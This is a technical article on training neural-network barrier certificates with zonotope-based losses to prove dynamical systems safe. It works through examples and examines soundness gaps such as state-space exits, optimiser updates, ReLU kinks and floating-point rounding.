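The states with B(x) = 0 form the zero-level set. L_f B is the Lie derivative, the rate at which B changes as the system moves:

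L_f B(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

If the Lie derivative is negative on the zero-level set, every trajectory there is moving toward the negative side. *Construction of Parametric Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems using Interval Analysis* (2015) describes this as the dynamics pushing the state back, and requires it for every disturbance that can act on the system.

The three conditions rule out any trajectory that goes from an initial state to an unsafe one without leaving the state space. Suppose such a trajectory starts at time 0 and reaches an unsafe state at time T. Let b(t) = B(x(t)) be the value of B along the trajectory. Then b(0) ≤ 0 and b(T) > 0. Since b is continuous, there is a last time s before T at which b(s) = 0, and b is positive from then until T. By the chain rule, the slope of b at time s is L_f B(x(s)), which is negative because x(s) lies in the zero-level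 set. Since b(s) = 0, b must then be negative just after s, which contradicts b being positive there. So no such trajectory exists.

The proof uses the strict inequality, because a slope of exactly zero would not prevent b from rising later. It also assumes that the trajectory stays in the state space, because the conditions do not constrain B outside it. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) includes this assumption in its version of the theorem.

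Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, derive the same result from Nagumo's theorem. In the form they use, if a system has only one trajectory from each starting state and f nowhere points out of a closed set, then no trajectory can leave that set. The argument above does not require trajectories to be unique. This is useful because Kranzlmüller and colleagues assume only that f is continuous, which allows several trajectories from the same state.

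Some definitions are stricter, such as one quoted in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) that requires the Lie derivative to be zero or negative on the whole domain. An example that shows the difference is the system dx/dt = −x with states from −2 to 2, initial states from −1 to 0.5 and unsafe states from 1.5 to 2. The function B(x) = x − 1 satisfies the three conditions above, because its only zero is at x = 1, where the Lie derivative is −1. But B fails the stricter definition, because the Lie derivative is +0.5 at x = −0.5, where the state is rising towards 0.

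Ratschan credits the version with the zero-level set to Prajna and Jadbabaie. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses it under the name "strict barrier certificate". This version allows more functions B, but one of its inequalities must hold on a set that depends on B. Most of the method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues deals with that inequality.

### Three hinge losses

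Each condition becomes a hinge term on a guaranteed bound. Let l be the lower bound of B over the unsafe set and u the upper bound of B over the initial set. Suppose that several pieces together cover the zero-level set, and let vᵢ be the upper bound of the Lie derivative over piece i. With a margin ε > 0 for the two strict conditions, the losses are

- unsafe-set loss: max(0, ε − l)
- initial-set loss: max(0, u)
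- Lie-derivative loss: the sum of max(0, vᵢ + ε) over all pieces.

The total loss is their sum. If it is zero, all three conditions hold by the general argument for sound losses, and the system is safe.

The bounds l and u each come from one forward pass that propagates the initial or unsafe set through the network as a zonotope, so each set must be a zonotope or fit inside one. In one benchmark, the unsafe region is x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0, which is bounded by a parabola. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a zonotope with five generators to enclose the part of this region that lies in the state space. The zonotope's slanted edges touch the parabola at x₂ = ±0.5 and ±1. The zonotope extends beyond the state space, which makes the condition harder to satisfy than necessary.

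A two-dimensional example is small enough to work out by hand. Let f(x) = (−x₁, −x₂), so that every state moves straight towards the origin and slows down as it gets closer. The state space is [0, 4]², the square in which both coordinates lie between 0 and 4. The initial set is [0.5, 0.9]², the unsafe set is [2, 3]² and the margin is 0.1. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use the same f and state space, with more sets, in one of their benchmarks. Both coordinates shrink towards 0, so trajectories cannot leave the state space. The system is safe because trajectories that start in the initial set never reach the unsafe set.

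Let the network be a single linear layer, which makes B an affine certificate, and suppose it starts as

B(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5.

On the unsafe set, x₁ + x₂ lies between 4 and 6, so the lower bound of B is 2.5 and the unsafe-set loss is zero. On the initial set, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 1.8, so B reaches up to 0.3 and the initial-set loss is 0.3. Its derivative with respect to the bias is 1. A gradient step of size 0.5 on the bias alone therefore gives

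B(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 2.

(A real step would also lower both weights by 0.45, but leaving them at 1 keeps the numbers round.) B now lies between −1 and −0.2 on the initial set and between 2 and 4 on the unsafe set, so the losses for both sets are zero and only the Lie-derivative loss remains.

### A zero-level set that moves

The initial and unsafe sets stay the same throughout training, but the zero-level set changes with every update of the network. In the example, the bias step moved it from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 to x₁ + x₂ = 2. With a nonlinear network, it can also bend, break into several parts or appear in a new place. Kranzlmüller and colleagues therefore compute a new enclosure of the zero-level set in every training iteration.

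This makes the Lie-derivative loss the hardest of the three to bring to zero. An update that lowers the loss on the current pieces can move the zero-level set to states where the Lie derivative is positive. The number of pieces can also change between iterations, which makes the loss jump. For example, if a piece with a hinge term of 0.1 splits into two pieces with terms of 0.08 each, the sum rises to 0.16 even though both bounds are tighter. The jumps affect training but don't invalidate the proof. In the training run that Kranzlmüller and colleagues illustrate, the network satisfies the conditions on the unsafe and initial sets while parts of the zero-level set still violate the Lie-derivative condition.

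Every valid network B has a zero-level set, so the problem is unavoidable. A path through the state space connects any initial state to any unsafe state. B must be non-positive at the initial state and positive at the unsafe state, and because B is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere on the path. A constant network cannot be a trivial solution, because it cannot meet both conditions.

### Enclosing the zero-level set

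The zero-level set of a network is generally a complicated curve or surface with no formula for its points. The method covers it with zonotopes by repeatedly splitting the state space. It starts with the whole state space, computes an enclosure of B's values over it and checks whether the enclosure contains zero. If not, the region contains no part of the zero-level set, and the method discards it. Otherwise, the method splits the region and repeats the check on each part.

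Splitting alone would keep many regions that the zero-level set crosses only at a corner, so Kranzlmüller and colleagues also shrink each region before splitting it further. The technique comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), which describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube whose coordinates are the factors β. Passing a zonotope through a network changes the shadow but not the cube. An input and its output therefore share the same factors, and a constraint on the output becomes a constraint on the input.

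Suppose a region consists of the states c + Gβ, and the enclosure of B over it is

a + gβ + hγ.

Here, a is the centre, g holds the coefficients of the factors shared with the input, and h holds the coefficients of the error factors γ from the activation layers. The term hγ lies between −r and r, where r is the sum of the absolute values in h. If B is zero at some state in the region, the factors of that state must satisfy

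−a − r ≤ gβ ≤ −a + r.

Any state whose factors violate either inequality cannot belong to the zero-level set, so the method can discard it. For an affine certificate, r is zero and the two inequalities become an equation.

The remaining set is a zonotope with extra constraints on its factors. Turning it back into an ordinary zonotope requires a lower and an upper bound on each factor. Computing the exact bounds takes two linear programs per dimension. Koller and colleagues compute approximate bounds by solving each inequality for one factor at a time, with all other factors set to their most favourable values. On 45 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, their verifier needed an average of 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds with the exact bounds, and 277.6 subproblems and 1.0 second with the approximate ones, so the approximation lost almost no tightness.

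In the worked example, the state space [0, 4]² consists of the points x₁ = 2 + 2β₁ and x₂ = 2 + 2β₂. Inserting these into B = x₁ + x₂ − 2 gives

B = 2 + 2β₁ + 2β₂,

which is zero only if β₁ = −1 − β₂. Since β₂ is at least −1, β₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds with the two factors exchanged. Both coordinates are therefore at most 2, and the square shrinks from [0, 4]² to [0, 2]². Three quarters of the state space are gone without a single split.

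The gradient of B is (1, 1), so the Lie derivative is −x₁ − x₂. It equals −2 on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, so the condition holds there. But the box [0, 2]² also contains the origin, where the Lie derivative is 0. The upper bound over the box is therefore 0, and the Lie-derivative loss is max(0, 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

Gradient descent cannot remove this loss. For any positive weights w₁ and w₂, the upper bound over the box is −w₁ − w₂ + |w₁| + |w₂| = 0. Changing the bias moves the far edges of the box but not its corner at the origin. The loss is therefore positive with zero gradient, even though the network is already a valid certificate. Only a finer enclosure can remove the loss.

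A cut at x₁ = 1 gives the regions [0, 1] × [0, 2] and [1, 2] × [0, 2]. In the left region, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and x₂ = 1 + β₂, so B = −0.5 + 0.5β₁ + β₂. Setting B to zero gives β₂ = 0.5 − 0.5β₁, which lies between 0 and 1, so x₂ lies between 1 and 2 and the region shrinks to [0, 1] × [1, 2]. The same calculation shrinks the right region to [1, 2] × [0, 1]. In both boxes, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so the upper bound of the Lie derivative is −1 and each hinge term is max(0, −1 + 0.1) = 0. The total loss is zero, which proves that no trajectory from [0.5, 0.9]² reaches [2, 3]².

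Splitting without shrinking would have worked less well. Splitting [0, 2]² at the midpoint of each coordinate gives four squares. One of them, [0, 1]², touches the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 only at the corner (1, 1), but it also contains the origin, so its hinge term would still be 0.1. Shrinking with the constraint on the factors reduces this square to the single point (1, 1), where the Lie derivative is −2.

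When the network has hidden neurons, shrinking also depends on splitting, as the spike network from the first section shows. To find the inputs at which its output equals 0.5, one can enclose the output minus 0.5 over the piece from 0.4 to 0.5. The result is −0.5γ, where γ belongs to the error of the middle neuron. The shared factor β has cancelled, so the constraint doesn't limit β and removes no inputs. After splitting the piece at 0.45, every neuron is either on or off throughout each half. The enclosure is then 0.5β in the left half and −0.5β in the right half, and setting these to zero gives exactly x = 0.425 and x = 0.475.

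Koller and colleagues tested combining the two steps in ordinary verification, where the constraint describes unsafe outputs rather than zeros. On ACAS Xu, shrinking reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. On average, the extra calculation took about as much time as it saved (0.8 seconds per question with shrinking, 0.7 without), but the slowest question took 15 seconds instead of 33.

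The choice of where to split also affects the number of subproblems. Koller and colleagues split the input or neuron that contributes most to the size of the output enclosure, measured by the F-radius. On ACAS Xu, a rule based on the network's slope at the centre of the region needed about 14 times as many subproblems. Kranzlmüller and colleagues control their enclosure with three settings: the number of rounds, the number of splits and the number of dimensions to split along.

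Training can fail if these settings are too coarse. In one benchmark, f contains an exponential and a sine. A network with two hidden layers reached zero loss in none of ten runs with two rounds of four splits, and in nine of ten with two rounds of eight splits.

### Bounding the Lie derivative

For the affine certificate, the gradient of B is the same at every state. When B is a network with hidden layers, its gradient varies within each piece of the enclosure, so the method has to enclose the gradient, then f, then their product.

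A backward pass through the network, like the one in ordinary backpropagation, encloses the gradient of B with respect to the state, not the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A forward pass first encloses the inputs to each activation layer. The backward pass then starts with 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself. At each linear layer, it multiplies the current enclosure by the transpose of the weight matrix W, which is exact. At each activation layer, it encloses the derivative of the activation function over the range of inputs from the forward pass, and multiplies the current enclosure by this one. At the end of the backward pass, the enclosure contains the gradient of B at every state in the piece.

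The method encloses all the velocities that f gives in the piece. A linear system needs only an affine map, while other systems need techniques such as interval arithmetic.

The Lie derivative is the inner product of the gradient and f, so the last step multiplies two zonotopes. Let the gradient lie in p + Pβ and f in q + Qγ, and write pᵢ and qⱼ for the columns of P and Q. Multiplying out gives

p·q + Σⱼ γⱼ (p·qⱼ) + Σᵢ βᵢ (q·pᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ βᵢγⱼ (pᵢ·qⱼ).

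This is not a zonotope, because it contains the products βᵢγⱼ. But each product lies between −1 and 1, so the method replaces each one with a separate new factor. The upper bound of the Lie derivative is then p·q plus the absolute values of all the other inner products.

A hidden neuron in the worked example shows how these steps combine. Let

B(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

The hyperbolic tangent is zero only at zero, so the zero-level set is still the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, and the boxes [0, 1] × [1, 2] and [1, 2] × [0, 1] still cover it. On the first box, the input z of the neuron ranges from −1 to 1. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0.42 at both ends. Both components of the gradient therefore equal 0.71 + 0.29β, with the same β. The velocities are f₁ = −0.5 − 0.5γ₁ and f₂ = −1.5 − 0.5γ₂. The terms of the product are as follows:

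| Part of the product | Contribution to the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Centre times centre | 0.71 · (−2) = −1.42 |
| Centre of the gradient times generators of f | 0.71 · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.71 |
| Generator of the gradient times centre of f | 0.29 · 2 = 0.58 |
| Generator times generators | 0.29 · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.29 |
| Sum | 0.16 |

The bound is positive, so the hinge term is 0.26, although the Lie derivative is at most −0.42 anywhere in this box. Plain interval multiplication gives a tighter bound here. The gradient components lie in [0.42, 1] and the sum of the velocities lies in [−3, −1], so their product is at most −0.42. The zonotope product is looser because it replaces βγ₁ and βγ₂ with new factors that vary independently of β, γ₁ and γ₂. The Lie derivative is largest when β, γ₁ and γ₂ are all −1. Both products are then +1 and lower the result by 0.29, but the zonotope bound adds 0.29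 instead.

This excess shrinks quickly as the pieces get smaller, because it is proportional to the spread of the gradient times the spread of f. Four squares with sides of 0.5, placed along the line from (0, 2) to (2, 0), also cover the zero-level set. In each square, the neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the gradient components lie between 0.79 and 1. The excess falls from 0.58 to 0.11, and the upper bound of the Lie derivative becomes −1.07. B also satisfies the other two conditions, so the total loss is again zero. With the hidden neuron, the proof uses four pieces instead of two, although the zero-level set is the same.

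There are other ways to bound the gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) encloses it between two linear functions of the state. It finds these functions by starting at the last layer and repeatedly bounding the product of the layers' Jacobians (their matrices of derivatives). An earlier method it describes uses a backward pass with intervals, which gives only constant lower and upper bounds on each component of the gradient. Both methods verify a closely related kind of barrier function.

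### The training loop

Before the main training, Kranzlmüller and colleagues fit the network for ten epochs to a radial basis function around the initial set, a smooth function whose value depends only on the distance from its centre. Each iteration then runs through the following steps:

1. Enclose B over the unsafe set and compute the unsafe-set loss.
2. Enclose B over the initial set and compute the initial-set loss.
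3. Cover the zero-level set of the current network with zonotopes.
4. For each zonotope, enclose the gradient and f, multiply them and compute the hinge term.
5. Add up all the losses and update the weights by gradient descent.
6. Stop if the total loss was zero, and otherwise return to step 1.

Training updates the weights by differentiating the loss through the enclosures, as it does for robust classifiers. The Lie-derivative loss already contains the derivative of B, so its gradient with respect to the weights involves the second derivatives of the activation functions. In the tanh example, changing the weights changes the range of the neuron's input, which changes the lower bound of 0.42 on the slope.

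Edwards and colleagues train networks to satisfy the same three conditions, but they alternate between training the network and checking it with a solver for logical formulas over real numbers. They note that such solvers do not in general scale well to higher dimensions when the formulas are nonlinear, and name interval bound propagation as a possible replacement.

The published algorithm updates the weights after calculating the loss but before testing whether it is zero, so the network it returns has had one more update than the network with zero loss. With plain gradient descent the two networks are identical, because all hinge terms are flat at zero loss and the gradient is zero. But Kranzlmüller and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser whose momentum from previous steps can move the weights even when the current gradient is zero. A program that follows the published order could therefore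 return a network that the proof does not cover. Testing for zero before the update, as ART does, avoids this.

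## What can make the proof invalid although the loss is zero?

A loss of zero proves safety only if the theorem behind the loss applies to the system and the computer evaluated the bounds correctly. Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove that their loss is sound for a differentiable network and exact arithmetic, but they do not test these assumptions with counterexamples. The counterexamples and calculations without a named source are new analysis, and most are simple enough to check by hand.

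### A Lie derivative of exactly zero

If the third condition allowed a Lie derivative of zero, an unsafe system could have a valid certificate. Suppose a single state x rises at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, with initial states from −1 to −0.5 and unsafe states from 0.5 to 1. Every trajectory from the initial set then reaches the unsafe set. The function B(x) = x³ is negative on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set and zero only at x = 0, where its Lie derivative, 3x², is also zero. B would therefore count as a valid certificate, although it rises again immediately after x = 0 and becomes positive.

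*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* states the condition with "≤", and its solver searches only for states where B is zero and the Lie derivative is positive, so it would accept x³ as a certificate. The theorem as printed is wrong, although such a false certificate is unlikely in practice because the training rewards negative Lie derivatives at the samples.

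Without the margin ε in the set-based loss, an enclosure of the zero-level set that had shrunk to the single point x = 0 would give a loss of zero. The margin prevents this because every enclosure of the zero-level set contains x = 0, so the upper bound of the Lie derivative is at least 0 and the hinge term is at least ε.

If only one trajectory passes through each state, the strict inequality can be made non-strict whenever the gradient of B is not zero. This condition excludes x³, which fails because it is flat at 0. But Kranzlmüller and colleagues assume only that f is continuous, so several trajectories may pass through the same state, and a nonzero gradient is then not enough. For example, take dx/dt = √|x| and B(x) = x. The gradient is 1 and the Lie derivative at x = 0 is 0. A trajectory that starts at −1 reaches 0 after two time units. It may stay there, or it may continue as x = (t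 − 2)²/4 and reach +1 two time units later.

In exact arithmetic, any positive margin is enough. The margin's size has no meaning on its own, because multiplying B by ten also multiplies the Lie derivative by ten without moving the zero-level set.

### Trajectories that leave the state space

The three conditions cannot rule out a trajectory that leaves the state space and comes back. Consider the rotation f(x) = (−x₂, x₁), which carries every state counterclockwise around the origin at one radian per time unit. Let the state space be the flat box [−2, 2] × [0.1, 1], the initial set [−1.6, −1.4] × [0.4, 0.6] and the unsafe set [1.4, 1.6] × [0.4, 0.6]. The affine certificate B(x) = x₁ then passes every test:

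- On the unsafe set, B is at least 1.4.
- On the initial set, B is at most −1.4.
- On the zero-level set, x₁ is 0 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 1, so the Lie derivative −x₂ is at most −0.1.

With a margin of 0.05, the total loss is exactly zero, but the trajectory from (−1.5, 0.5) still reaches the unsafe set. It leaves the state space after 0.26 time units, passes below the origin, crossing x₁ = 0 from left to right, and re-enters the state space on the other side after 3.53 time units. After 3.79 time units, it reaches (1.5, 0.5), the centre of the unsafe set.

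Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude without qualification that no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set. This is defensible on a narrow reading, because they define f only on the state space, so a trajectory ends where it leaves that space. But a real vehicle or robot arm keeps moving, and its engineers want to know what happens next.

The problem affects one of the paper's own benchmarks, a linear system with eight state variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues print its velocity as the list x₁, …, x₈ followed by a weighted sum, which is nine entries for eight variables. The system comes from *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, where Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate give it as a single equation of eighth order. Written out for eight states, each of the first seven variables changes at the rate given by the next one (dx₁/dt = x₂, and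 so on up to dx₇/dt = x₈), and the last obeys

dx₈/dt = −(576x₁ + 2400x₂ + 4180x₃ + 3980x₄ + 2273x₅ + 800x₆ + 170x₇ + 20x₈).

(The bare 576 in the original equation is presumably a misprint for 576x₁, which Kranzlmüller and colleagues have.) The state space is [−2.2, 2.2]⁸, the initial set is [0.9, 1.1]⁸ and the unsafe set is [−2.2, −1.8]⁸.

At the centre of the initial set, where every variable equals 1, x₈ falls by 14,399 per time unit, and it needs to fall by only 3.2 to leave the box. Every trajectory from the initial set leaves within 0.0003 time units, after which the barrier conditions no longer apply to it. In that time the first seven variables move by less than 0.001 from values near 1, so they cannot reach −1.8. The certified statement is therefore true but proves very little. The same happens in the versions with four and six variables, where the last variable initially falls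 by 11,136 and 14,209 per time unit. In four further benchmarks, with three to nine variables, the first variable rises at a rate of at least 0.97 in a box 0.6 wide, so these trajectories also leave the box.

The original problem had a similar defect. Its state space is a ball of radius 4 around the origin, but the centre of its unsafe ball, (−2, …, −2), is 5.66 from the origin. The unsafe set is therefore entirely outside the state space, so no trajectory that stays inside the state space can enter it. Kranzlmüller and colleagues at least chose a box that contains both sets.

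The eight-dimensional system is in fact safe, for a reason that needs no state space. Define

u = 576x₁ + 1824x₂ + 2356x₃ + 1624x₄ + 649x₅ + 151x₆ + 19x₇ + x₈.

Inserting the dynamics gives du/dt = −u, so u shrinks towards zero and never changes sign. Since all variables are positive on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set, so is u, and no trajectory can get from one set to the other, however far it moves in between. This argument gives the affine barrier certificate B = −u − 1000, whose Lie derivative is −1000 wherever B is zero. The network used for this benchmark could therefore have represented a suitable certificate, but a zero loss on the box does not distinguish such a certificate from one that fails outside the box.

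One of several ways to close the gap is to require a negative Lie derivative wherever B is zero, not only inside a box, as *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) does. The rotation example fails this test at (0, −1), where the Lie derivative is +1. But without the box, the zero-level set may extend to infinity. A finite number of zonotopes cannot cover such a set, so the proof then needs an algebraic argument like the one with u.

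*LLM2Cert* (2026) keeps the bounded state space but requires the whole safe set to lie inside it before concluding that trajectories stay in the safe set. An affine certificate can never meet this requirement, because its safe set consists of all states on one side of a plane and is therefore unbounded.

For networks with hidden layers, the set-based loss could enforce a similar requirement by treating the border of the state space as unsafe. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so this adds 2n enclosures of B and 2n hinge terms, or 16 of each for eight variables. If B is positive on every face, a trajectory would have to cross the zero-level set before leaving the box, which the Lie-derivative condition rules out. No certificate could meet this requirement on the eight-dimensional benchmark as it stands, because trajectories do leave the box, so the box would have to be larger. For systems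 whose velocity never points out of the box, such as one in which every state moves straight towards a corner, it is enough to check f on the faces.

### The weights that the proof covers

The published algorithm makes one more update after the loss reaches zero. In this update, Adam still moves each weight by a running average of its past gradients, divided by a running measure of their size.

A one-dimensional example shows that this can destroy a certificate. Let dx/dt = −x on the state space [0, 4], with initial states from 0 to 0.98, unsafe states from 1.12 to 2 and a margin of 0.1. Let B(x) = x − c, where training adjusts only c. The initial-set loss is zero when c is at least 0.98, and the unsafe-set loss is zero when c is at most 1.02. Training starts from c = 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 1 in each of the first five iterations, so Adam lowers c by 0.1 each time.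 At c = 1, all three losses are zero and B is a valid certificate.

The algorithm then updates once more. With a momentum setting of 0.3, which Kranzlmüller and colleagues use for most benchmarks, c falls to 0.967. With 0.9, which they use for two, it falls to 0.914. Both results assume Adam's usual setting for the size of past gradients. In both cases, B is now positive at the initial state 0.98, and the program returns a function that violates the second condition.

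Testing for zero before the update, or keeping a copy of the old weights, prevents this, and the actual program may already do one of these. Kranzlmüller and colleagues say their code will be in the next release of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis. *Manual v2026*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, lists the training of verifiably robust networks among CORA's functions, but not the training of barrier certificates.

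### Networks with kinks

The barrier theorem needs a differentiable B, and a ReLU network has kinks. Software usually assigns ReLU the slope 0 at its kink, which can give a completely wrong derivative when several kinks coincide. Consider

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10.

For every x between −1 and 1 this equals x, so its true slope is 1. But at x = 0 the first two neurons are at their kinks and contribute 0 to the computed slope, while the third contributes −1, so the computed slope is −1. With dx/dt = 1, a program that evaluates the derivative at the only zero of B finds a Lie derivative of −1 and accepts the certificate, although every trajectory rises through that point.

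An enclosure avoids the error if it uses the whole interval [0, 1] for the slope of any neuron whose input range touches zero. The slope of B at 0 then lies in [−1, 3], and the positive upper bound keeps the loss above zero.

The theorem also has to change to cover points where several linear pieces of B meet, because each piece has its own gradient. As a trajectory passes such a point, B initially changes at a rate equal to the inner product of f with one of these gradients. If all these inner products are negative, B falls and the original proof still holds. A ReLU network can therefore serve as a certificate if the loss bounds the Lie derivative for every adjacent piece.

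*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* uses polynomials or the hyperbolic tangent as activation functions instead of plain ReLU, because the certificate's Lie derivative must exist. Kranzlmüller and colleagues give the number of layers and neurons for each benchmark but don't name the activation function. This doesn't matter for eight of their thirteen benchmarks, where the network is a single linear layer. The other five need a smooth activation or the stronger treatment of kinks.

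### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. In double precision, the standard format with about 16 significant digits, a computer that works from left to right and rounds downwards gets 0.

Suppose the upper bound of B over the initial set is 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5. Its true value is 0.5, but the computer gets −0.5 because of rounding, so the initial-set loss is zero although the condition is not proven. Weights this large are unusual, and with ordinary weights the rounding errors are many orders of magnitude smaller. But the initial-set loss has no margin, so even an error in the last digit can decide whether it is zero.

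Numerical errors have invalidated barrier certificates in practice. Peruffo and colleagues ran SOSTOOLS, which finds polynomial certificates by numerical optimisation, on their eight benchmarks. It returned five candidates. The exact solver Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another and ran out of time on the remaining three.

Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such failures in classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to decide every case exactly but relies on a solver that rounds. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, used it to find the image nearest to violating the property, and then randomly changed that image's pixels by up to 0.0000002. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network. In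 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. The implementation with the fastest and least precise convolution accounted for 32 of the 82.

False proofs were harder to obtain from verifiers based on enclosures. One of them, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. This looseness happened to prevent false proofs there, but Jia and Rinard could still obtain one from CROWN by designing the network's weights themselves.

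Set-based training falls between these two situations. Its bounds are loose, like those of CROWN, so the true values of B usually stay some distance from the limit. But training adjusts the weights until the computed bounds just satisfy their inequalities, and in principle this could happen through a rounding error in those bounds as easily as through a real improvement. However, there is no adversary, and nothing rewards the enormous weights that make such errors large.

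Rounding can also affect the network after verification. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a robustness certifier that uses exact fractions and has a formally verified implementation. Its proofs assume that the network computes exactly, but the network rounds when it is used. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for disturbances of about 0.000002 or less, far too small to matter. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy stayed at 98.3%. But of the 9,549 test images certified as robust, at least 24 had a nearby image that the rounding network classified differently. For a similarly manipulated CIFAR-10 network, the number was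 370.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed network rounds its results.

This second problem is serious for classifiers and for networks that control a machine. It is much less serious for barrier certificates, because B only needs to exist as a mathematical function with the stored weights, and nobody has to run it after the proof is complete. However, if f contains a neural controller, that controller runs on a computer, and its rounding errors change the dynamics.

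One can also verify the program code, including its rounding, but the tools are not yet dependable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports the results of eight program verifiers on 912 questions.

In this 2025 comparison, the verifier PeSCo declared 10 false properties true in its plain configuration and 27 in another, in which it produced only 19 correct proofs. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in its plain configuration, but it settled only 162 of the 912 questions.

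The standard remedy for rounding errors in the bounds is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact result. Rump (1999) implemented this for MATLAB in *INTLAB* by switching the processor's rounding direction, and reported speeds close to those of ordinary arithmetic. CORA once used INTLAB but later replaced it with its own interval arithmetic, whose first version ignored rounding errors. With zonotopes, rounding makes even the affine map inexact, so the program also has to collect the errors in an extra generator.

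A larger margin is simpler, but Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen by intuition guarantees nothing. In the example with 2⁵³, a margin of 0.1 would not have caught the error. A margin works if it exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error. Suppose an affine certificate for the eight-dimensional benchmark has weights between −1 and 1. The absolute values of the terms in its Lie derivative then add up to at most about 31,700. Allowing for 20 successive roundings, the error is below 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision but can reach about 0.04 in single precision, the format common on graphics processors. A margin of 0.001 would therefore be ample in double precision but too small in single precision. The initial-set loss would need a margin too.

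Murray's certifier follows the same principle. It computes how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the input region and requires that much extra distance from the decision boundary. It rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and took only milliseconds per image.

The most thorough remedy is to check the final weights once with a separate program that uses exact arithmetic or outward rounding. The check would also detect an update made after the zero test, a wrong slope at a kink or a simple programming error. Separate verification is then needed after all, but the method keeps its main advantage over the train-and-check cycle if the single check succeeds. The time needed depends on the solver. For the eight-dimensional system of Peruffo and colleagues, one check with Z3 took 32 seconds on average. Z3 handles only polynomials, so systems with exponentials or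 sines need a different solver, such as dReal.

### Errors in the model

Even a flawless proof concerns the equation dx/dt = f(x), not the machine that the equation describes. Suppose the true velocity is f(x) + d(x), where each component dᵢ of the error is at most δᵢ in absolute value. The Lie derivative then changes by at most

|∂B/∂x₁|·δ₁ + … + |∂B/∂xₙ|·δₙ.

If this sum is smaller than the margin ε everywhere on the zero-level set, the Lie derivative stays negative and the certificate remains valid. The computed bounds often allow a sum larger than ε. For B(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 2 and f(x) = (−x₁, −x₂), two boxes were enough to prove that the Lie derivative is at most −1 on the zero-level set. Both components of the gradient are 1, so the third condition still holds for any error below 0.5 in each velocity, although the margin was only 0.1.

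However, the same error could break the assumption about the state space. On the edge x₁ = 0 of the square [0, 4]², the modelled velocity in the x₁ direction is 0, so even a tiny error can push the state out. An engineer who allows for model errors therefore has to check the border again.

Training can also account for known error bounds. The program adds the box of possible errors to its enclosure of f before multiplying by the gradient, so a zero loss proves the property for every error in the box. This makes the loss harder to bring to zero, but the tolerance is in physical units, whereas ε depends on the scale of B. The same method can account for rounding in a neural controller, or for the short delay before a digital controller reacts to a new state, if their effect on the velocity can be bounded.

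CORA can estimate the limits δᵢ from measurements. It fits a model to the data and enlarges the model's uncertainties until the predicted sets contain the recorded behaviour, which Althoff and colleagues call reachset conformance. But recordings are finite, so a machine may behave differently in a situation that nobody measured, and no training loss computed from f can detect this.

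## How does the method scale with the number of state variables?

A sound loss is useful only if training can bring it to zero in a reasonable time. Kranzlmüller and colleagues state that their method "scales well with the system dimension" (the number of state variables). They tested it on systems with two to nine variables. The results below come from their preprint, which they submitted for review on 5 May 2026.

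### Thirteen benchmarks and three other tools

Five of the 13 benchmarks have linear dynamics, three have polynomial dynamics, and five contain other functions, such as sines. Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained ten networks per benchmark, each starting from different random weights, and report the share of successful runs and the mean time.

The experiments use a network, learning rate, momentum and enclosure settings chosen separately for each benchmark. According to the paper, the networks were selected because they gave the fastest runs with 100% success. If the same ten seeds were used to choose the settings and to produce the final results, the success rates are somewhat too optimistic. An engineer with a new system would also have to search for good settings, and the reported times don't include this search.

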